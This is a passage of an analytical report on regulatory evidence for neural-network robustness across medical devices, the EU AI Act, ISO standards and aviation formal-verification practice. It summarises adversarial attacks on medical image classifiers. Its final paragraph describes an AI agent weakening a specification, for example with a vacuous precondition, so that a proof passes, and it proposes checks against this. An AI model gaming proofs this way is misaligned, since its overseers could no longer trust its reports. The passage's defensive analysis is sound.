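The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of authorised medical devices that use AI. The list had 1,614 entries when it was updated on 4 September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the previous year's total as 1,451 and reports that no authorised device uses generative AI.

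Most manufacturers use the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 of 1,247 devices (96%) that had taken this route, based on an earlier, shorter version of the list. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the FDA as saying that its review focuses on overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies were diverse enough for the intended use. Equivalence is weak evidence of robustness, because the earlier device may never have been tested against attacks either.

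The FDA has separate security requirements for medical devices that can connect to the internet. Manufacturers must submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses, along with a list of the device's software components. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also lists model evasion, another term for attack by adversarial example, among the threats to consider. The draft recommends testing on independent data that represent the intended patients. FDA guidance is not binding, and this draft does not call for a proof of robustness.

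In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Chung and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in photographs of skin. Each was right roughly nine times in ten on unaltered images. PGD attacks with full access to the networks reduced all three to zero accuracy, and attacks designed on a separate network were also highly successful. These were research models, so the results do not show how often such attacks would succeed against authorised products. Finlayson and colleagues also identified a motive, since a clinic might alter images to justify a more expensive treatment to an insurer.

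### Why a doctor's review changes the demand

A doctor who reads the scan independently limits the damage an attack can do. Suppose a network misses 10% of tumours, and a radiologist finds 90% of the ones it misses. The last column of the table is for a radiologist who has come to trust the network and reads only half of the scans it has cleared.

| | Radiologist reads every scan | Radiologist reads half of the cleared scans |
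|---|---|---|
| Tumours missed in normal use | 1% | 5.5% |
| Tumours missed if an attack blinds the network | 10% | 55% |

If the radiologist reads the scan in full, the attack removes the network's help but leaves the patient no worse off than with the radiologist alone. An adversarial example should not mislead the radiologist, whereas fog can affect both a car's camera and its driver. A radiologist also has minutes to decide and can order another scan, while a car may have a fraction of a second.

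How well a doctor's check protects against an attack depends on how the hospital uses the network. If the network decides which scans a doctor sees first, or at all, an attack can delay or remove the check. Some devices are designed to work without this check. LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018, diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. In the trial behind its authorisation, it missed 13% of patients with more than mild disease. That error rate would be unacceptable in a flight control system, but a useful comparison is with patients who would otherwise have had no eye examination.

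Anyone can put tape on a road sign, but changing the pixels of a scan usually requires breaking into the hospital's systems or working there. A certificate for small pixel changes is therefore more relevant to an attacker who edits scans than to one who puts stickers on signs. But someone who can edit a scan can also replace it with a healthy patient's, which would fool both the network and the doctor. A digital signature that reveals any change to the file would protect against both attacks and cost much less than a robust network.

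Proofs suit some medical devices better than image readers. A guide to robustness under the AI Act from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump that must keep the dose within the manufacturer's limits. Such a pump may have only a few inputs, so a verifier might prove that the dose stays within those limits for every possible input. A few lines of conventional code that cap the dose would guarantee the same thing without a proof about the network. Neither method would prevent a dose that is within the limits but wrong for the patient at that moment. Preventing that would require a specification that relates the dose to blood sugar.

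### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only law among these rules that mentions adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in recruitment and border control and many safety-related products, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which they may achieve through backups, and must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

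Words such as "appropriate" leave the provider and the authorities to decide how much resistance is enough. AESIA quotes the Act's recital 75, which describes technical robustness as a key requirement and suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it operates outside set limits. A monitor with a safe fallback could therefore contribute to compliance with Article 15, even without any proof about the network.

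The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these requirements only indirectly to cars and aircraft. The EU has to take them into account when it writes rules for those sectors, as EASA has begun to do. The direct obligations were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

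- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and education
- 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates

The EU delayed the obligations partly so that companies would have technical standards to work with, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. One of the two drafts that matter most for Article 15, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. AESIA described it in December 2025 as still in development.

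The second draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, covers cybersecurity. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is forecast for January 2027. It has a section on measures against adversarial examples and another on testing, in which the provider identifies relevant attacks, designs the tests and states what the attacker is assumed to know. These steps address several of the faults that have discredited published defences. But the draft offers no guarantee of protection against all attacks, and where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the documentation.

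The quality of the tests will matter more than their presence. AESIA's guide, which is not binding, illustrates robustness with a network that detects false reports. The tester randomly changes 5% of the words in a sample of reports and checks whether the decisions hold. Suppose that a report has 200 words and that its classification flips if one particular word becomes any of ten others, from a vocabulary of 10,000. Changing ten words at random hits the weakness about once in 20,000 attempts:

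10/200 × 10/10,000 = 0.00005

A test with 1,000 altered versions of this report would miss the weakness about 95% of the time, while someone who knew of the weakness would need to change only one word to exploit it. AESIA's test is reasonable for accidental variation, but it would be poor evidence that a system can resist attack.

### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series offers

Developers who want to use proofs can follow ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023 that describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods. Part 3, which covers statistical methods, is still a draft (ISO/IEC, 2025). According to that draft, formal methods can be sound, though sometimes incomplete, while statistical methods are not sound but can explore a wider range of inputs and find counterexamples. Formal methods also require a detailed statement of the expected response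 before the assessment starts, whereas statistical methods can leave part of it implicit in the test data.

Part 3 distinguishes four kinds of property, partly in line with Part 2:

| Property | What the assessor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The output stays the same under a given disturbance | A rotated picture of a car is still classified as a car |
| Sensitivity | The output changes only within a set range | A small error in a glucose reading barely changes the insulin dose |
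| Relevance | The right inputs influence the output | A tumour detector responds to the tissue and not to a label on the film |
| Reachability | A system under the network's control reaches, or avoids, certain states | A vehicle never enters the opposite lane |

Stability corresponds to local robustness, and reachability corresponds to closed-loop verification. Relevance is the hardest to prove because it usually needs a person's judgement. Part 2 also discusses changes in arithmetic and reordered calculations, which can invalidate a certificate when the network moves to another chip.

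The series provides methods but leaves the acceptance limits to the developer. Under the draft of Part 3, the developer must set a threshold in advance and justify it. The network then counts as robust if its measured drop in performance is below that threshold. A developer who set the threshold at 20 percentage points could call a network robust after its performance fell by 15. An authority has to judge the threshold as well as the measurement before accepting such a result.

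None of these standards or laws requires a proof. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, the United Nations rules leave the choice of evidence largely to the manufacturer, and Article 15 requires appropriate measures. A future harmonised standard could make proofs the normal way to comply for small networks, but prEN 18282 would still let a provider justify an alternative.

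### The sectors compared

| Sector | Evidence accepted | Treatment of attackers | Role of proof | Who bears the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Learning assurance and measurements of the finished model, for now mainly for low-criticality functions | Separate information-security assessment | Admissible, not required | Mainly developers, who cannot yet sell networks for the most critical functions |
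| Cars under the UN rules | Safety case, simulation, track and road tests, monitoring in use | Separate cybersecurity approval, focused on electronic intrusion | Optional evidence in the safety case | Passengers and other road users, with recalls and liability for the manufacturer |
| Medical devices in the US | Equivalence to an existing device, performance data | Security plan; draft guidance mentions altered inputs | Optional | Patients, and doctors who rely on the result |
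| High-risk systems under the AI Act | Documented measures and tests, later harmonised standards | The law names adversarial examples | Optional | People affected by the system, with legal duties on the provider |

### Too little evidence or too much caution?

This comparison may show that cars and medical devices reach the public on too little evidence. A low average crash rate does not rule out an attack that works on every car with the same software, and pedestrians bear that risk without choosing it. Manufacturers set many of their own thresholds, and separate safety and security reviews can both miss an adversarial sticker. Regulators can clear a medical device because it is similar to an older one. Crash records and clinical studies do not resolve these objections, because the people who collected this data were not studying attackers.

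The opposite reading is that aviation's standard is stricter than the benefit warrants. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 377 injury crashes in 100 million miles, while its cars have about 67. If an authority kept such cars off the road until someone proved their networks robust, every 100 million miles driven by people instead would add about 310 injury crashes. Attacks would have to cause that many to cancel the cars' advantage. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or roughly four per million hours at an average of 20 miles per hour. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single failure of a car would be about 1/4,000 of human drivers' total serious crash rate.

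This argument is weaker for airliners. A network in an airliner usually replaces equipment and crew procedures that already work extremely well, so it could do much more harm than good. The argument is stronger for small private aircraft, which have much higher accident rates, and the FAA already allows more frequent failures in the smallest aeroplanes for this reason. The standard a network should meet therefore depends on what it replaces as well as on the worst harm it could do.

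The benefit argument is also much stronger for accidents than for attacks. Crash data can show whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver in ordinary traffic, and a proof about pixel changes would add little. No comparable record exists for attacks, and an authority that waited for one would have to let people get hurt first. It could instead accept the crash data for ordinary driving and require independent testers to attack the finished car with stickers, posters and false signs at normal speeds. Such a test would not prove that the car is safe from attack, but it would cost far less than proving the network robust and would not have to delay the cars for years.

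## What a proof could replace in a safety approval

EASA and the authorities for cars and medical devices treat a proof about a neural network as optional evidence. But for conventional aircraft software, aviation authorities have accepted proofs in place of some tests for about twenty years. Their conditions for accepting those proofs are the best available guide to what a proof about a neural network might replace.

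### The precedent in conventional software

Under DO-178C, authorities judge software by how rigorously the developer has worked, and much of that work is testing. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development. (Moy's employer, AdaCore, sells proof tools, and other contributors worked for Airbus and Dassault-Aviation, which use them.)

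The previous version, DO-178B, recognised kinds of verification other than testing, but much of its guidance referred only to tests. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), the applicant alone had to convince the authority that a proof deserved credit, and users complained that nobody had objective criteria for judging one. Applicants with proofs about neural networks are in much the same position today.

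For conventional software, a supplement called DO-333 settled the matter in 2011. A proof can now meet a few of the standard's objectives or be the main evidence for many of them, under three conditions:

- The method must be sound, so that it never reports a false property as proved.
- The developer must identify and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver.
- The developer must qualify the proof tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its purpose, unless someone checks its results in another way.

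DO-333 also provides a substitute for measuring test coverage, since a proof runs no test cases. Take a function that limits a rudder command x to 30 degrees either way:

if −30 ≤ x ≤ 30, return x

if x > 30, return 30

if x < −30, return −30

The developer proves that the code does what each line requires, and checks that the three cases cover every possible x without overlapping. Data flow analysis then shows that the result depends only on x, not on a leftover value in memory. Finally, someone reviews the code by hand for instructions that no requirement calls for.

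Airbus used this approach for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Military Embedded Systems notes that DO-333 documents the A380 case, which dates from 2002. For each function, an engineer wrote what must be true of the inputs and what must then be true of the outputs, and a tool tried to prove that the code complied.

These proofs replaced unit tests, which run one function at a time on normal and abnormal inputs. Airbus kept integration tests because it had written the higher-level requirements in ordinary language and because timing depends on the real hardware. It also had to analyse the compiled program to confirm that the compiler had preserved the properties proved about the source code. Even so, Moy and Ledinot report that the method took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier.

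Dassault-Aviation experimented with proofs about abnormal inputs to the flight control software of its business jets. Its tools proved about 85% of a few hundred assertions by carrying ranges of values through the program, much as interval bounds do for a neural network. The company had never covered these assertions by testing, so the proofs supplemented a manual analysis.

The table applies DO-333's four activities to neural networks.

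| Activity | Conventional function | Network with a few inputs | Camera network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove every requirement | Usually possible | Often possible | Possible only around individual images |
| Show that the requirements cover every input | Check the list of cases | Possible if an older algorithm or table gives the right answers | Nobody can write down which pixels are a runway |
| Show that outputs depend only on the intended inputs | Automatic analysis | Easy, because each input has a known meaning | Any pixel may affect the output, including irrelevant background |
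| Find code without a requirement | Manual review | No weight has its own requirement, but a complete proved specification leaves no room for unwanted behaviour | No weight has its own requirement, and no complete specification exists |

The precedent therefore applies reasonably well to small networks that have a reference to compare against. Even for conventional software, NASA expected applicants and authorities to need more guidance than DO-333 gave, so it commissioned the study by Boeing and Rockwell Collins that produced *DO-333 Case Studies*.

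### ForMuLA: proofs about the remaining life of a bearing

EASA and Collins Aerospace investigated the same possibility for machine learning in a joint project called Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), which reported in April 2023. Their example was a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment from measurements of their condition over time. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. The stakes are modest because, according to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), operators can rely on such algorithms only for maintenance tasks that do not affect safety.

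The project examined three kinds of property. Stability is the equivalent of local robustness for a network whose output is a number. If f(x) is the estimated life for the measurements x, the requirement is

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Suppose the network estimates that the bearing will fail after 400 hours, and δ is 20 hours. A proof guarantees that the estimate stays between 380 and 420 hours when vibration readings vary by up to 10%. The proof would still hold if the bearing failed after 250 hours, even though the estimate of 400 would be wrong by 150 hours.

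Monotonicity rules out some of these errors. If the measurements show more wear, the estimated life must not increase. An engineer can justify this requirement from physics without knowing the right estimate for any particular bearing, which makes it a good candidate for a specification.

"Robustness" has a narrower meaning here than in most research on adversarial examples. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, uses it for behaviour near the boundary of the operational design domain, and describes stability as the property related to adversarial inputs. An applicant who claims "robustness" should therefore say which property they mean.

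*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) explains how the Collins team proved such properties. The team replaced each requirement, which should hold for every input, with many local versions, each covering the neighbourhood of one point in the test data. They combined a fast method that computes bounds on the possible outputs with simulations that search for counterexamples. The results confirmed that the method works on this network. However, Kirov and colleagues left for future work how closely the local properties approximate the global one, so the proofs do not cover bearings whose measurements lie between the tested neighbourhoods.

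Collins also contributed three of these networks to the yearly verification competition. In the tasks that Ladner and colleagues describe, between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%, or the measurements shift in one direction by 5% to 20%. Other tasks require the estimate to stay within a given range whenever the inputs stay within given ranges. The 2026 winner settled all 62 tasks, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17, but it proved nothing about Collins's much larger second network.

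EASA's summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some key objectives of the agency's concept paper, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. An accompanying EASA notice goes further, saying that the project identified some formal methods as efficient means of compliance, particularly for the stability objectives. But the report recommends no specific method or tool, and a demonstration on maintenance software does not commit EASA to accept a proof for something more critical. Collins also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Cofer's slides say that one of the project's goals was to position the company as a technology leader.

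### What the MLEAP project concluded

The EU-funded Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), which drew on ForMuLA's results, compared formal methods with the alternatives. The table summarises its assessment, as given in the executive summary of EASA's May 2024 *MLEAP* report.

| Property | Formal methods | Statistical tests | Field trials and expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the training data barely change the trained network | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
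| The trained network is stable | Suitable | Suitable | Limited confidence |
| The network handles rare and extreme cases | Useful with statistical tests | Suitable | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios |
| The right inputs influence the output | Useful with expert judgement | Not suitable | Expert judgement |
| The system reaches or avoids certain states | Suitable | Not suitable | Not suitable |

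The consortium found that engineers can mostly prove only local properties, except for networks with few inputs. Most of the tools were academic. The consortium recommended combining methods to cover as much of the input space as possible. EASA disclaims responsibility for the consortium's conclusions. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) also combined methods, at Airbus, to check the stability of networks that predict the stress on an aircraft part. They ran attacks and several proof methods in sequence, which reduced the time needed for the check.

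The limits that MLEAP described in 2024 remain. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa's review of 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025, found that methods still struggled with large models and had little real-world validation. The review excluded cybersecurity studies, so it is better evidence about accidental failures than about attacks.

### A ladder of guarantees

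No standard ranks the guarantees a proof can give, so the ranking below is this report's own. Its last column is a judgement of what would be reasonable, not a description of what authorities accept.

| Guarantee | Test or doubt it removes | What remains | Plausible uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Certificates at test points | Repeated tests of small disturbances around those points | Inputs between the points, wrong but stable decisions, larger disturbances | Maintenance tools and advisory functions at levels C and D |
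| 2. A property proved over the whole input range of a small network | Nearly all testing of that property, and doubt about untested inputs | Sensors, missing requirements, effects of a series of decisions | Small networks that replace a table or algorithm, eventually at levels A and B |
| 3. A proved monitor and fallback | Doubt about the network's worst behaviour, for the hazards the monitor covers | Independent sensing, a safe fallback, attacks that trigger it constantly | Taxiing, low-speed vehicles, drones that can land or hover |
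| 4. A proof of the whole system against a model of its environment | Doubt about whether individually acceptable decisions add up to an accident | Whether the model is accurate and covers all real conditions | Critical control functions with few variables and well-understood physics |

**Certificates at test points** replace tests that try many variations of the same input. Suppose 16 measurements of a bearing may vary and a tester tries ten values of each. Testing all 10¹⁶ combinations for that one bearing would take over 300 years at a million runs a second. A certificate covers all of them and the values in between. It cannot replace ordinary accuracy testing, because the developer still needs test data to show that the original estimate was right.

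**A proof over the whole input range** removes the dependence on test points. In Clavière's talk *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Collins presents a way to do this for small networks, by dividing the input range into regions and trying to prove a limit on the error in each. Such a limit needs a reference, for example an older algorithm g that the network f is meant to imitate. For a region with centre c, simple arithmetic gives

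|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(c)| + |f(c) − g(c)| + |g(c) − g(x)|

Suppose the network recommends an altitude, and at the centre of the region it differs from the algorithm by 100 feet. If a verifier proves that the network's output changes by at most 150 feet within the region, and the algorithm's changes by at most 200 feet, the error is at most 450 feet everywhere in the region. If the error limit were 400 feet, the developer would divide the region and repeat the analysis on each part. Such a result would meet EASA's demand for a bound on generalisation without assuming how often each input occurs.

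Sometimes a complete check needs no verifier. The method in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* requires a network to agree with an existing policy at every point on a complete grid of inputs. With five inputs and 100 values of each, the grid has 10 billion points, and a computer that runs the network a million times a second could check them all in under three hours. If the product also rounds every input to a grid point before using it, the network never receives an unchecked input. A grid for camera images would be far too large to check this way.

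Whole-range analysis also finds faults. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. It showed that the network always turned away from a nearby intruder flying in the same direction, as intended, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. An applicant could have submitted only the first result, which is a reason to demand a list of proved properties and to question what is missing from it.

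**A proved monitor and fallback** do not require the first two guarantees, or any proof about the network, so they are the most practical choice for many camera systems, provided that the monitor has its own source of information.

**A proof of the whole system** comes closest to what a safety assessment covers, because it is about accidents rather than outputs. Attempting one can reveal collisions like those of the early ACAS Xu networks, which proofs about single advisories missed. For a camera system, the proof depends on a model of the camera's images, and no developer has shown that such a model matches the real world well enough.

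### Supplement or requirement

Airbus's experience and MLEAP's recommendation to combine methods both support treating proof as a supplement to testing. At Airbus, each proof replaced the tests of one property and left the rest of the approval unchanged. This approach can begin immediately at levels C and D, where statistical evidence can support much of the case. At levels A and B, it leaves a large gap because no feasible amount of testing can cover what the proofs omit.

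A stricter rule would make proof a condition for approval at those levels. Cofer comes close to proposing this for networks with a small number of well-defined sensor inputs. Cofer thinks these networks could be suitable even for level A if the developer followed the full learning assurance process and justified the absence of unintended behaviour. The developer could do this with formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. For level D, Cofer suggests that black-box testing could be most of what is needed.

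Authorities approve conventional level A software without a proof, but those approvals rely on traceability and coverage checks that do not work for a neural network. A proof would fill that gap, so requiring one for networks would not be a double standard. The requirement is feasible for a network with five inputs. For a large camera network, it would amount to a ban under present methods, and an authority that wanted a ban should say so openly instead of setting a condition that nobody can meet.

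The condition would also have to name the property, because a developer could otherwise easily prove something trivial, such as that a steering command never exceeds the mechanical limit of the wheel. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, address this problem with a structured argument. In their FAA-sponsored study, a hypothetical level A system uses three cameras to align an aircraft with the runway centreline after touchdown. They hold that developers must connect the network's robustness, accuracy and data to the hazards of the whole system, since analysing the network in isolation is not enough.

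Their argument has three parts, called the overarching properties. Intent means the stated behaviour is what the aircraft needs, correctness means the product does what is stated, and innocuity means anything else it does is harmless. A proof about the network mainly supports correctness. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit. The study is not FAA policy, though, and its authors say the approach needs further work.

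### The guaranteed safe AI programme

A more ambitious proposal came from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which is about AI systems in general. They ask developers for three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model

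For an aircraft, this would be the fourth rung of the ladder. For an AI system that advises people or carries out open-ended tasks, the world model would have to include human behaviour, and the specification would have to define harm.

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. Even with good rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. At best, Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations of the real world over short periods. A proof about a physical machine is also harder to check than a proof in mathematics, because someone has to inspect the machine as well as the argument.

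The programme's supporters reply that they claim a guarantee only relative to the world model, and that the model can include uncertainty. It must allow for everything that could happen, but it does not have to predict exactly what will. The driverless shuttle from the discussion of backup controllers shows both the strength and the drawback of this reply. The calculation for 20 m/s assumed a dry road, but a cautious model could allow for much weaker braking.

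| Weakest braking the model allows | Distance at which the monitor must brake |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (dry road) | 54 m |
| 2.5 m/s² (wet road) | 98 m |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 231 m |

The distance in the last row is safe on all three surfaces without a weather forecast, so Dickson's point about measuring starting conditions is not decisive here. But a shuttle that brakes for everything within 231 metres is almost useless in a city. The operator could measure the road's grip and use a shorter distance when the road is dry, but the guarantee would then depend on that measurement.

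The reply is therefore convincing where the danger depends on a few physical quantities whose limits engineers know. In aviation, DO-333 already requires developers to justify the assumptions behind a proof. The reply is much less convincing for a system whose harm depends on what people believe or decide, because nobody knows the limits of human reactions. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would probably rule out every useful action.

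### If AI makes proofs cheap

The work of writing proofs has long discouraged developers from using them, and AI is quickly reducing it. In 2026 Murray used AI tools to write much of a machine-checked proof about rounding errors, and two researchers used an AI programming tool to build a verifier that came second in the yearly competition. Collins Aerospace (2026) warns that code-like material from language models is hard for people to inspect and maintain. It suggests having the models produce designs and other material in forms that engineers can check by proof, inspection and testing.

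For conventional software, AI could extend Airbus's method to many more functions by writing both the code and the proof. For neural networks, it could build better verifiers and independent proof checkers, and write a new proof after every retraining. These gains do not require trusting the AI, as long as a small, reliable program checks each proof.

Two obstacles would remain even if proofs were free. First, some of the properties that developers want are false, so no AI could prove them. The 17 counterexamples for the Collins networks, for instance, disprove the properties they were found for. The developer would have to change the network or accept a weaker requirement. Second, proofs about large networks may still be slow in the worst case, although AI could find better methods or design networks that are easier to verify.

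The specification is the harder obstacle. If an engineer sets the rudder limit at 30 degrees when the aircraft can safely tolerate only 20 at high speed, an AI will prove in seconds that the code obeys the limit, and the aircraft will still be unsafe. AI can also help with the specification by drafting requirements, looking for situations they leave out, and simulating what would happen if the system met them exactly. But an authority still has to decide which risks are acceptable, and only evidence from the physical world can show whether the model of the aircraft is right.

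Making proofs easier to produce also creates a new risk. An AI agent that must deliver a successful proof may weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. In the extreme case, it could write a precondition that no input satisfies, such as x > 30 and x < −30. Any statement about the output is then true because no input can contradict it, and a proof checker will accept the result. An authority can guard against this by having people who did not write the proof review the specification. It can also require an example input that satisfies each precondition, and check that the proof fails when someone deliberately adds a fault to the network.
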